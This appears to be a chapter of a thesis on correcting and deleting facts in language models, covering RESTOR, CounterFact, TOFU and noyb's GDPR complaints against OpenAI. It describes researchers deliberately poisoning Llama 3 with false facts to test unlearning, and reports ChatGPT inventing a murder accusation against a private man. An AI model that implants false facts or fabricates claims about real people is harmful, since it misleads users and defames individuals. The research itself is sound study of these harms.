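If a model gave the right answer before it was trained on a false one, removing the false answer might bring back the right one. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They first measured how many of these facts Llama 3 8B got right. They then corrupted the model by training it on 3,000 passages containing false versions of the facts, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Each false claim appeared about 60 times. They then applied unlearning methods to the corrupted model, using the false passages but no text with the right answers.

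The original model never saw the false passages, so it serves as the retrained reference. It answered 65.8% of the questions correctly. False facts alone lowered accuracy only slightly, but mixing in correct facts about unrelated subjects lowered it further. With four unrelated facts in each passage, accuracy fell to 45.7%.

The researchers compared three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the words of the false passages less likely. The KL method, named after a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, pushes the model's predictions on those passages away from what they were. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, treats the passages as examples of bad answers. The table covers the facts that the original model got right and the corrupted one got wrong, and shows the percentage with each outcome.

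| Method | True answer returned | New wrong answer | False answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4 | 20.2 | 6.4 |
| KL | 39.2 | 49.7 | 11.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3 | 66.3 | 12.4 |

Gradient ascent would score about 88% on a test that checked only whether the model had stopped giving the false answer. In most of those cases, though, the model gave another wrong answer. Its overall accuracy fell to 35.3%, below that of the corrupted model, while NPO brought accuracy back up to 63.4%.

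The formulas suggest a reason. For each token in the false passages, let r be its probability now divided by its probability in the corrupted model. Gradient ascent pushes down the logarithm of the token's probability with a constant force, which can be set to 1. Differentiating NPO's formula gives a force of

2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ),

where β is a positive constant. This also equals 1 at the start, when r is 1, but it shrinks towards zero as the token becomes unlikely. NPO therefore eases off once it has dealt with the falsehood, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing and probably damages other knowledge. Rezaei and colleagues found that gradient ascent spoiled 32% of the answers that had survived the corruption, compared with 4% for NPO.

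Accuracy after KL rose from 42.0% to 57.7% when the unlearning text contained only the false facts, without the unrelated ones. A maker who can pick out the false sentences may therefore do better by unlearning only those than by unlearning whole documents.

NPO could restore the true answers without ever seeing them, so the corruption had hidden them without erasing them. This is useful for corrections but worrying for Marta Lindqvist, because replacing her number with a made-up one might leave the real one recoverable.

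Recovery worked best for kinds of fact that the original model knew well, such as citizenship, and mostly failed for causes of death and awards. In a harsher test, the researchers replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five of the famous people, so that Mandela might replace anyone called John. Accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%.

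The set-up also favoured unlearning, because the corruption came last and the researchers confined both the corruption and the unlearning to the same small set of added weights. A claim that a model picked up early in training could be harder to separate from everything else it learned. And if the model learned about the migraine extract only from the 2019 trial and articles about it, it has no earlier, correct answer to go back to.

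### CounterFact: edits that were never true

Much of the evidence on knowledge editing comes from CounterFact, a benchmark that also replaces true answers with false ones. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it together with the editing method ROME. Earlier benchmarks often used new answers that already had a high probability under the model, which made editing look easier than it was. CounterFact's 21,919 records therefore use false answers that initially have a low probability.

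*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) gives an example of an edit that changes the singer Selma Kurz's place of work from Vienna to London. The benchmark checks whether the edited model gives "London" a higher probability than "Vienna", both for the original question and for reworded versions. It also checks that the edit hasn't changed the answers for similar people, such as Leibniz, whose place of work should still be Vienna. On GPT-2 XL, ROME passed 100% of the direct checks, 96.4% of the reworded ones and 75.4% of those about similar subjects.

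Researchers have since made the last check harder. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) puts the edited statement before the question about the similar subject, which makes the model more likely to repeat the new answer. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still uses the basic scoring.

None of these checks can show whether a method has updated a fact or corrected an error. As with the Space Needle, the record doesn't specify whether Kurz moved to London or had worked there all along. "London" should now rank above "Vienna" either way, so an edit that produced either reading would pass. A question about her earlier career would distinguish the two readings, but it has no right answer here because the move is invented. The dated version of CounterFact used to test PRISM Edit does include questions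 about the past, but only because it treats every edit as an update.

The same gap appears in the text that edited models write. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine, and the model then made up a career to match, describing him as the inventor of the first vaccine. They present ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to maintain them. An untrue target suits that purpose because the model can't have learned it beforehand.

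Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, came closer to testing real corrections. They found that Llama 2 7B answered 37% to 61% of the questions on three common benchmarks correctly before any editing. So they collected thousands of questions that each of three models got wrong, and tried to correct those. One fine-tuning method, which had scored about 100% on the older benchmarks, corrected only around 60% of the errors in two of the models.

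Putting the correct fact in the prompt was among the best methods on direct questions, and the only one that clearly helped when the researchers asked in other ways. But it did poorly when a user kept telling the model it was wrong. Slocum and colleagues found the same pattern when they used prompts to implant falsehoods, which makes it more likely that the weakness comes from prompting rather than from the claims being false.

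Even this benchmark doesn't separate errors from outdated facts. Its main example of a hallucination is a model that names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist instead of Jakub Pachocki. Sutskever held that post before Pachocki, so the answer was once correct. None of the benchmark's five kinds of test checks whether the edited model can still identify Sutskever as the former chief scientist.

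## False statements about real people: two complaints against ChatGPT

Researchers invented most of the errors in these experiments, but chatbots also make errors of their own about living people. In Europe, those people can turn to data protection law. The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI under it, one about a wrong date of birth and the other about a double murder that never happened. Both statements are false, but the answer that worked for the migraine extract, "that is false, and it never was true", suits neither well.

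### A date that OpenAI could block but not correct

Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer known for his legal battles with Meta, founded noyb, a nonprofit in Vienna. In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed that he was that person, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024).

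noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes how ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date when asked for Schrems's birthday. Schrems asked OpenAI to rectify or erase the date, and OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct it. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but this would also block everything else ChatGPT could say about him. That is a serious drawback for a public figure. A student who asked about Schrems's court cases, for example, would get no answer because of an error about his birthday.

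Methods such as MEMIT could already change single facts in 2024, so OpenAI's reply may seem surprising, but such changes can be incomplete. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) used MEMIT on GPT-J to replace "Trump" with "Macron" as the last name of the US president. The edited model answered "Macron" to the original prompt but still answered "Trump" when they asked about the president in a different way. A date of birth corrected like this could be wrong again when someone rephrased the question.

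### The answer that each right calls for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Norway is outside the EU but applies the regulation as a member of the European Economic Area. The UK has its own version, which Marta Lindqvist in Leeds would rely on.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This duty applies whether or not anyone complains. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17, the "right to be forgotten", lets them have data erased in certain circumstances, for example when a company no longer needs the data or has used them unlawfully. That right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

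These rules are easy to apply to a customer database, where a clerk can overwrite or empty a field. A language model has no such fields, so the rights have to be restated as descriptions of how the model should behave. The table shows one way to do this.

| Provision | "When was Max Schrems born?" | "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" (the man in the murder story) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | The true date, or no date | A true description, or none |
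| Rectification, Article 16 | The true date | A true description |
| Erasure, Article 17 | I don't know. | I don't know. |

Under the accuracy principle, the company can either correct false data or delete it. Only correction requires a true answer to replace the false one. Erasure can also apply to accurate data. Lindqvist would need Article 17, the right to erasure, because her number is correct.

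The law does not separate outdated facts from false ones as the thesis does. If a model names someone's former employer as the current one, the statement is inaccurate today, though it was once true, and rectification means supplying the current employer. The regulation doesn't require the model to explain whether the original statement was outdated or had always been false. Supplying the current employer is enough for a payroll database, but a chatbot also gets questions about the past, and answering "she never worked there" would be a new inaccuracy.

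### Why "I don't know" suits a wrong birthday

Correcting a date of birth means the model gives out the real one. This might do Schrems little harm because he is a public figure, but most people have good reason to keep the date private, since banks and phone companies use it to verify callers. They would also have to tell OpenAI the true date to get the wrong one corrected.

noyb's own description of the fault points to a different target. It criticised ChatGPT for giving wrong dates "instead of telling users that it doesn't have the necessary data". This is the answer for a private fact, applied to a false one. In the terms of the Levi identity, the model should carry out only the first half of a revision, giving up the false date without adopting the true one.

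The other target answers have to change accordingly. If someone asks whether Schrems was born on 3 March, the model should say "I don't know" whether the date is right or wrong. If it said "that is false" to wrong dates only, a stranger could find his birthday by trying at most 366 dates. Answering "I don't know" leaves a user who has already seen a wrong date uncorrected, but that seems a small loss for a birthday.

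"I don't know" may also be more honest here than it would be for Lindqvist, whose number could still be in the weights. A model that keeps getting a birthday wrong may well never have learned it. But a wrong answer to an open question doesn't prove that, given Elhelo and colleagues' results across question formats.

### The murders that never happened

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, and tried to murder a third. It added that the two boys had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, and nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime.

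Some details in the answer were right. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025, points out that Trondheim is Holmen's home town and that he has three sons. The gap between the ages in the story was also close to a real one. These details make the answer worse, since a neighbour who recognised the family might believe the rest. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), published the same day, Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it, because some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

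Holmen had written to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. In the complaint, noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" its model so that it produces accurate results about him. It also asks the authority to temporarily restrict the use of his data, and suggests a fine. It alleges only a breach of the accuracy principle.

OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that the case concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained web search, which it said improves accuracy. noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it could look him up, but objects that the incorrect data may still be in the model, and that companies can't just hide false information from users while still processing it internally.

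### Denying an accusation without spreading it

According to the table of target answers for false facts, ChatGPT should say that Holmen never murdered his sons. Including this in a reply to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" would be a serious mistake, because an employer who had never heard the story would learn of it and probably wonder where it came from.

Retracted papers are different because their claims are already in circulation. A student reading the lutetium paper needs to know that Nature withdrew it. Holmen's complaint describes his fear that the story about him might leak into his community. But when he complained, he was the only person known to have read it, so a standing correction would have had no readers who needed it.

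If someone asks a general question about Holmen, the model should therefore leave the murders out and say something like "I don't have reliable information about a private person of that name". But if someone asks directly whether he killed his sons, "I don't know" is nearly as damaging as the accusation, because it treats the matter as unsettled. "I know of no evidence that he did" is better. A model could give that answer about anyone with no criminal record in its training text, so it wouldn't reveal that someone had complained. It resembles the answer for a retracted claim that nobody has refuted. It is weaker than the truth, which is that he didn't kill them, but the model could say that only if it had learned something about Holmen in particular.

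Teaching ChatGPT that Holmen is innocent could backfire. Slocum and colleagues found that training a model on documents can make it bring up a claim where it doesn't belong. If OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT on thousands of documents about Holmen's innocence, the model might mention the murders to someone who had only asked where he lived. noyb's request for accurate results would be safer if saying nothing about the murders also counted as accurate.

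Holmen let noyb use his name, and the BBC published his photograph, so people who have read the coverage may now ask ChatGPT about the complaint. ChatGPT should tell them the full story, including that it made the accusation up. This answer repeats the accusation, but Holmen chose to make it public in order to have it corrected. ChatGPT should not give such an answer about someone who had complained to OpenAI in private.

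### Where the story could have come from

Some false accusations have an identifiable source. Microsoft's Copilot said the court reporter Martin Bernklau had committed crimes he had only reported on, presumably because his name appeared alongside those crimes in his articles. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and found no connection between Holmen's name and any murder.

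The correct details are harder to explain. ChatGPT could have guessed Trondheim, one of Norway's largest cities, from a Norwegian name. It could also have guessed that Holmen had three sons, though it is less likely to have guessed both correctly. Holmen may instead have supplied some of the details himself. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off, but also that Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same conversation. A chatbot receives the earlier part of a conversation with each new question, so it would have had access to anything he had mentioned. noyb has published only a screenshot of the accusation, not the rest of the conversation. It conceded to the BBC that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer.

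The Decoder put the question to ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, and none of them repeated the accusation. noyb says the answer could be reproduced from other user accounts but hasn't shared evidence. The Decoder's failure to reproduce it is weak evidence against Holmen's claim, because OpenAI had updated ChatGPT in the seven months since he used it. It also doesn't cast doubt on the screenshot, since the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

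It does bear on whether the model had learned the story or improvised it. Nolte and colleagues show the difference with two questions to GPT-4o. Asked to choose a colour, the model spread its probability over several answers, but asked who was president of the United States in 2023, it put nearly all the probability on one answer. If ChatGPT had learned that Holmen was a murderer, it should have kept repeating that story. Instead, noyb told the BBC that Holmen's searches that day had produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". This looks more like improvisation, though nobody outside OpenAI can test the August 2024 version now.

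If ChatGPT made up the murders, the standard remedy for unlearning would be useless. With no document linking Holmen to a murder, the forget set is empty, and the model retrained without it is the one OpenAI already has. noyb suggests that Holmen can't be sure the output has gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. Even that might not help, because a new model trained on the same text could make up a new crime. Removing every page that mentions him wouldn't guarantee that the model says nothing about him either. The model needs to say routinely that it doesn't know when asked about people it has little information on.

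### Is an invented statement personal data?

The rights to accuracy, rectification and erasure apply only to personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The murder story relates to Holmen because it names him and his home town. A made-up story can still be personal data, since Article 16 gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, which would make no sense if data had to be accurate to count. It would also be odd if the regulation covered small errors but not large ones.

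OpenAI warns in its terms that output may not accurately reflect real people, places or facts, and ChatGPT displays a reminder to check important information. One could argue that the output is therefore a prediction of likely words, which nobody should take as a statement about Holmen. noyb replies that a disclaimer doesn't remove a legal duty. This seems right about the output, because Holmen fears harm from readers who believe the story, and a small notice under the chat window won't stop everyone from believing it.

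Regulators disagree about whether the model itself contains personal data. The data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark have said that it doesn't. They argue that training turns text into abstract mathematical representations, and that the model learns only correlations between pieces of words. The Danish authority compares a model to a statistical report, which isn't personal data even if the statistician used personal data to write it.

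Nolte and colleagues take the opposite view and give four reasons:

- The format doesn't matter under the GDPR. An MP3 file can be personal data although nobody can read a name in its bytes.
- A user can type someone's name into a model and get information about that person, which isn't possible with a statistical report.
- Data needn't be fully accurate to be personal. A blurred photograph can still identify someone.
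- Their edit of the president's name shows that a model stores facts about people, since an engineer can change them.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, took a position between the two in a 2024 opinion. It said that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and must assess each case. Nolte and colleagues call the test for anonymity a very high bar. The test requires that nobody can extract personal data from the model by reasonable means, and that its outputs don't relate to the people in the training data.

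Their argument is convincing for Lindqvist's number, which the model would have memorised from a web page. It is less convincing for the murder story about Holmen, because that story isn't even a poor copy of something real, as a blurred photograph is of a face. The edit also proves less than they suggest. It shows that the weights determine the answer, but that is true of improvised answers too. Nolte and colleagues mention a related exception. If a user asks a model to check the spelling of a CV, the output contains personal data that the model never stored.

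The murder story may therefore have been personal data when ChatGPT displayed it, but may not have been in the weights beforehand. In that case, OpenAI can erase the stored conversation, which noyb says still exists. It must also take every reasonable step to keep ChatGPT from making similar claims, and a filter or a search tool might be enough for that, because there would be no false record in the weights to erase. Schrems has a better argument that something was stored, at least if ChatGPT gave the same wrong date each time, but noyb doesn't say whether it did.

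If the false statement is in the model, blocking it hides the inaccurate data without removing it, and noyb objects to this because it argues that the GDPR covers internal data as much as data a company shares. Nolte and colleagues agree that models can be personal data, but they suggest that some companies may not need to remove particular data from a model if they filter its output.

### What a person can find out

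Article 15 gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them, which could help settle whether a false statement was stored. Nolte and colleagues propose that a company answer such requests by giving its model many prompts about the person and listing the details it produces. Details that recurred would be more likely to be stored, but the company would have to warn that the list was incomplete and might include invented details.

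In another case, someone complained to the Dutch regulator in October 2023 after asking OpenAI for, among other things, a copy of all their personal data in its training text. According to the *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, OpenAI answered that it can't find everything about a person because its training text isn't indexed by person. OpenAI said it can search for a specific identifier, and that it found no trace of this person's email address. It also agreed to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The commission treated the complaint as settled after the complainant raised no further objection.

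This procedure works fairly well in Lindqvist's case, because a program can search for a phone number as a fixed string of digits. It wouldn't change what the current model had already learned, which would have to be deleted from the weights in some way. It would do little for Holmen, because there may be no document about the murders to find.

### Both complaints are in Dublin

Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. For OpenAI, that country is Ireland. In Holmen's complaint, noyb tried to avoid the Irish regulator by naming OpenAI's American company and arguing that the Dublin office was mostly a sales operation with no real control over the model. But noyb recorded in June 2025 that the Irish commission had still become the lead authority.

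The birthday complaint had taken the same route. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024. A month later OpenAI answered Schrems's request for access to his data, though noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the Austrian authority concluded that it wasn't solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the complaint was with a complaint-handling unit in Dublin.

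noyb records no decision on either complaint. Its case overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the birthday complaint as pending around October 2026, almost two and a half years after filing. Holmen's was still pending in November. So it remains open whether blocking counts as erasure, and whether a company that can't correct one date must stop its model from giving any.

The Data Protection Commission's more general report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. The chapters of observations cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none is devoted to accuracy. That doesn't indicate how the complaints will go, because the report concerns voluntary talks with companies before they launch products.

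The regulation may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The institutions must then negotiate a common text.

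White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states kept the existing one. The dispute over whether models contain personal data would therefore continue. A new Article 88bis would let companies develop and run AI on personal data without consent, based on their "legitimate interest". noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) disagrees, saying that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. People would keep the right to object.

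Neither White nor Cornelißen reports any change to the rules on accuracy, rectification or erasure. But Cornelißen reports that companies could more easily refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, which might make it harder for someone like Holmen to find out what a model holds about them.

One proposed rule addresses a problem similar to the one in the dispute between noyb and OpenAI. It concerns special categories of data, such as health data, that end up in an AI system without the company meaning to collect them. A company that found such data would have to delete them. If deletion was technically impossible, the member states would instead require the company to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. As drafted, the rule would not cover the data about Schrems, Lindqvist or Holmen, because dates of birth and phone numbers are not in the special categories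 and the GDPR deals with criminal convictions in a separate article.

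## Deleting what a model learned about a person: the invented authors of TOFU

If a regulator ordered a company to delete Marta Lindqvist's phone number from a model, someone would have to check that the number was gone. The strictest check is to compare the model with the retrained reference, a model trained on the same text without her number. A company is unlikely to retrain a commercial model over one phone number, so researchers study deletion on a small scale, using invented people.

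### Two hundred authors who don't exist

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known test of this kind, *TOFU* ("Task of Fictitious Unlearning"). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. Maini's team had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. One of them is Carmen Montenegro, who writes mostly historical fiction.

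Nobody can list every page from which a model learned something about a real person. TOFU uses invented authors, so the researchers knew the only source of the facts. The researchers had in mind a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article.

When the researchers first had GPT-4 invent the authors, it gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". A model could guess such answers without having learned them, so the researchers specified details such as each author's birthplace, birth year and genre, and took words for the titles from real books.

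The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all 4,000 questions. This raised its ROUGE score, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in order, from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set consists of 2, 10 or 20 authors, and the rest form the retain set. Another copy of Llama, fine-tuned only on the retain set, serves as the retrained reference.

This reference takes little compute to produce because it repeats only the fine-tuning, not the months of original training. But as with RESTOR's false passages, the last things the model learned were the facts to be forgotten, which probably makes them easier to remove than Lindqvist's number.

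### The truth ratio and forget quality

A model that no longer writes "historical fiction" may still consider it likelier than any other genre for Montenegro. Maini and colleagues measure this with a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded right answer | question)^(1/length)

GPT-4 supplies five wrong answers for each question, such as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance." It also rewords the right answer, because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually probable. The exponent turns the probability of a whole sentence into an average per token, so that length alone doesn't lower an answer's score.

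As a made-up example, suppose the fine-tuned model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.60 per token and the wrong ones 0.15 on average, for a truth ratio of 0.25. A reference model whose training data never mentioned Montenegro might assign 0.30 to both, for a ratio of 1. After a crude deletion, the right answer might get 0.05 and the wrong ones 0.20, for a ratio of 4. That ratio leaks information, though it may look like thorough forgetting, because a stranger with a list of four phone numbers could pick out Lindqvist's as the one the model rates least likely.

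A good result is therefore one that resembles the reference's, not one that is as high as possible. The researchers compare the two models' ratios across the whole forget set with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Take five questions with these ratios:

| Model | Truth ratios, in ascending order |
|---|---|
| After deletion | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1.1 |
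| Retrained reference | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 |

Four of the five ratios after deletion are 0.7 or lower, and none of the reference's are, so the gap at 0.7 is 0.8. No other point has a larger gap. If both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, a gap of at least 0.8 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. TOFU reports this p-value, 0.08, as forget quality. A high value is good here because it means the test can't distinguish the model from one that never learned about the authors. If the value is below 0.05, the usual threshold, the deletion has failed.

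The p-value also depends on the number of questions. With the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set, a gap half as large would give a p-value of about 0.003. Passing the test with only a few questions is weak evidence that two models are alike.

The four methods the researchers tried did badly. On the smallest forget set, forget quality for Llama never rose above 0.01. With more authors to forget, some methods passed the test but ruined the model. When asked about the future plans of an author called Raven Marais, one model produced a few sensible words and then "running running running". A broken model can pass because the ratio only compares right answers with wrong ones, and a model that produces gibberish gives both a low probability. TOFU therefore includes a separate score for how well the model answers other questions. In one run, accuracy fell sharply on the retained authors,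 less on real authors, and hardly at all on general knowledge.

Later methods did much better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), released five months after TOFU, reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest forget set.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The formal definition of unlearning demands much more than a good forget quality. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and D ∖ F the retain set. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. The definition therefore compares distributions of models. Yoon and colleagues define exact unlearning as

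distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D ∖ F)

for every D and every F within it. Large models can rarely meet this condition, so most work settles for approximate unlearning, in which the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance τ. A common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result may reveal about any one record. It requires, for every set S of possible outcomes,

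Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. Let S be the models that give Lindqvist's number when asked, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If one in 1,000 retrained models would give the number, then at most about 1.1 in 1,000 unlearned models may do so.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that exact unlearning requires more than agreement on a finite set of prompts. TOFU's test uses a finite set and compares one unlearned model with one reference. Guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition recommended using more than 500 copies of each model to estimate the distributions, but Maini and colleagues considered this too expensive for language models.

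### Three losses, only one of which contains an answer

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a question q and an answer a of n tokens, the ordinary loss is

ℓ(q, a) = −(1/n) Σ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

L(F) is the average loss over the forget set F. Gradient ascent minimises −L(F), which has no lower limit. A variant, gradient difference, minimises −L(F) + L(D ∖ F), which also preserves the answers about everyone else.

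*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) presents NPO as a fix for the collapse that gradient ascent can cause. It starts from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and leaves out the better answer. What remains is

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

where r is again the old answer's probability now divided by its probability before unlearning. With β = 1, the loss falls from 1.39 at the start to 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely, which is why NPO eases off while gradient ascent keeps pushing. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

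*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) observes that NPO does not require anyone to specify what the model should answer instead. Neither does gradient ascent. This saves the engineer some work, but because both losses specify only an answer to avoid, the model may name another genre, produce gibberish or give somebody else's phone number.

The third approach does specify an answer. The researchers behind TOFU pair each question in the forget set with one of 100 versions of "I do not know the answer" and minimise

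L_idk = L(D ∖ F) + L(F_idk)

where F_idk is the forget set with its answers replaced in this way. Nothing in this loss refers to the old answer, which may survive underneath. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, report a version of this method on TOFU. Overlap with the right answers fell from 0.98 to 0.01, so the model almost never gave them. But its probability score for the right answers fell only from 0.99 to 0.35. With gradient ascent, that score fell to 0.0009. They give no figure for a retrained reference, which would not score zero either, so it is unclear how much of the 0.35 is memory.

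### A dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues use "unlearning" only for matching the retrained reference, and they use other terms for the rest. The table applies their terms to Lindqvist's number.

| Name | What the engineer does | What a stranger who asks for the number gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Matches a model trained without the forget set | Whatever that model would answer |
| Suppression | Makes the old answer less probable, as gradient ascent and NPO do | Anything else |
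| Obfuscation | Disrupts the model's internal activity on the subject | A confused or uncertain answer |
| Editing | Writes in a different answer | The new answer |
| Refusal | Trains the model to say "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Inference-time intervention | Leaves the weights alone and, for example, filters the output | A blocked answer |

They worry mainly about testing. TOFU provides a retrained model for comparison, but some later studies use its questions without that model and count any failure to give the old answer as success. RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, has no such model. With this scoring, the method that blocks answers most reliably ranks best, regardless of what remains in the weights.

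One of their examples concerns a model trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning. If a test only checks that the model can't reproduce those solutions, the model can pass and still be better at mathematics from having trained on them. A model retrained without the data would presumably lack at least some of that skill.

They also consider several objections, including that hiding the information is enough. They agree that it often is when the only goal is to control what users see. Another objection is that nobody can retrain a huge model for comparison. They reply that a researcher can use a stand-in, such as a smaller retraining study, and say what it leaves out. They accept "unlearning" as a general term, as long as people add qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and tie each one to a definite guarantee.

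That compromise seems right. The distinction is worth keeping because a company could truthfully tell Lindqvist that it had trained its model not to give her number, and she might think the number had been removed from the model. Even with a stricter vocabulary, though, it would still be unclear which of these outcomes she should want.

### "As if never trained" and "I don't know"

A model that never saw the forget set may still answer a question about it rather than output "I don't know", because it may have learned the answer from another source. If the forget set contains the parents' newsletter but a choir's contact list also has Lindqvist's number, the retrained reference can give out the number, and so can a perfectly unlearned model. Yoon and colleagues accept this because the newsletter no longer influences the model.

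The model may also answer correctly by guessing. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy improved significantly on held-out questions about other authors, although its training should have given it no information about them. The authors GPT-4 invented evidently still share patterns, despite the care that went into them.

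The model may instead make up a number, which could belong to someone else. Yoon and colleagues expect invented answers after information is removed, since unlearning was never meant to guarantee that the model would be accurate.

So when an ordinary user asks, "I don't know" serves Lindqvist better, because it doesn't depend on the company finding every page with her number and doesn't pass her problem on to another person.

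The retrained reference protects the number better against someone more determined. A stranger might offer the model a list of numbers, or download an open model and train it further. An "I don't know" learned for one kind of question could fail either way, whereas a model that never saw the number has nothing to recover. Guessing is not a threat here because a British mobile number has nine digits after the initial 07, which allows a billion combinations. Guessing matters more for facts with few possible values. A model can often guess someone's nationality from their name, and deleting data about that person won't prevent this.

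She needs both. The company should remove the influence of every page that has her number, test the result against the retrained reference, and also train the model to say that it doesn't know. That answer would then be true as well as safe.

Even the best score on TOFU wouldn't show that a method can do what Lindqvist wants. TOFU tests whether a model forgets everything about a person, but she wants it to forget one number and still tell parents in Leeds that she teaches the piano. Maini and colleagues call this "instance level" unlearning and leave it for future work.

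### Facts that other facts give away

Deleting a fact from a model may achieve little if the model can infer it from other facts. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano has been deleted, but the model retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

To measure this, they chose 200 facts that Llama 3 8B knew and 200 that Qwen2.5 7B knew, then applied five unlearning methods in several versions. After each attempt, they asked the model about related facts up to three steps away. They gave those it still affirmed with reasonable confidence to a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how easily it could infer the deleted fact. Effectiveness is the average of

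(rating before − rating after) / rating before

so 1 means complete success and 0 means no effect.

In most cases, effectiveness was at least 20% lower by this measure than when checking only the deleted fact, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. NPO gave the best result for Llama that left most neighbouring facts intact, and its effectiveness fell from 0.69 to 0.59. For another version of NPO, it fell from 0.18 to 0.01. Methods that scored higher on Llama mostly did so by damaging the neighbouring facts too.

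Some of the inferences are only good guesses. In one case, the model's confidence that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto, had dropped. The judge still inferred this fact from two claims the model treated as true, that the firm was known for its link with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned the building. A company can own buildings by many architects, so these claims make the deleted fact more likely but don't prove it.

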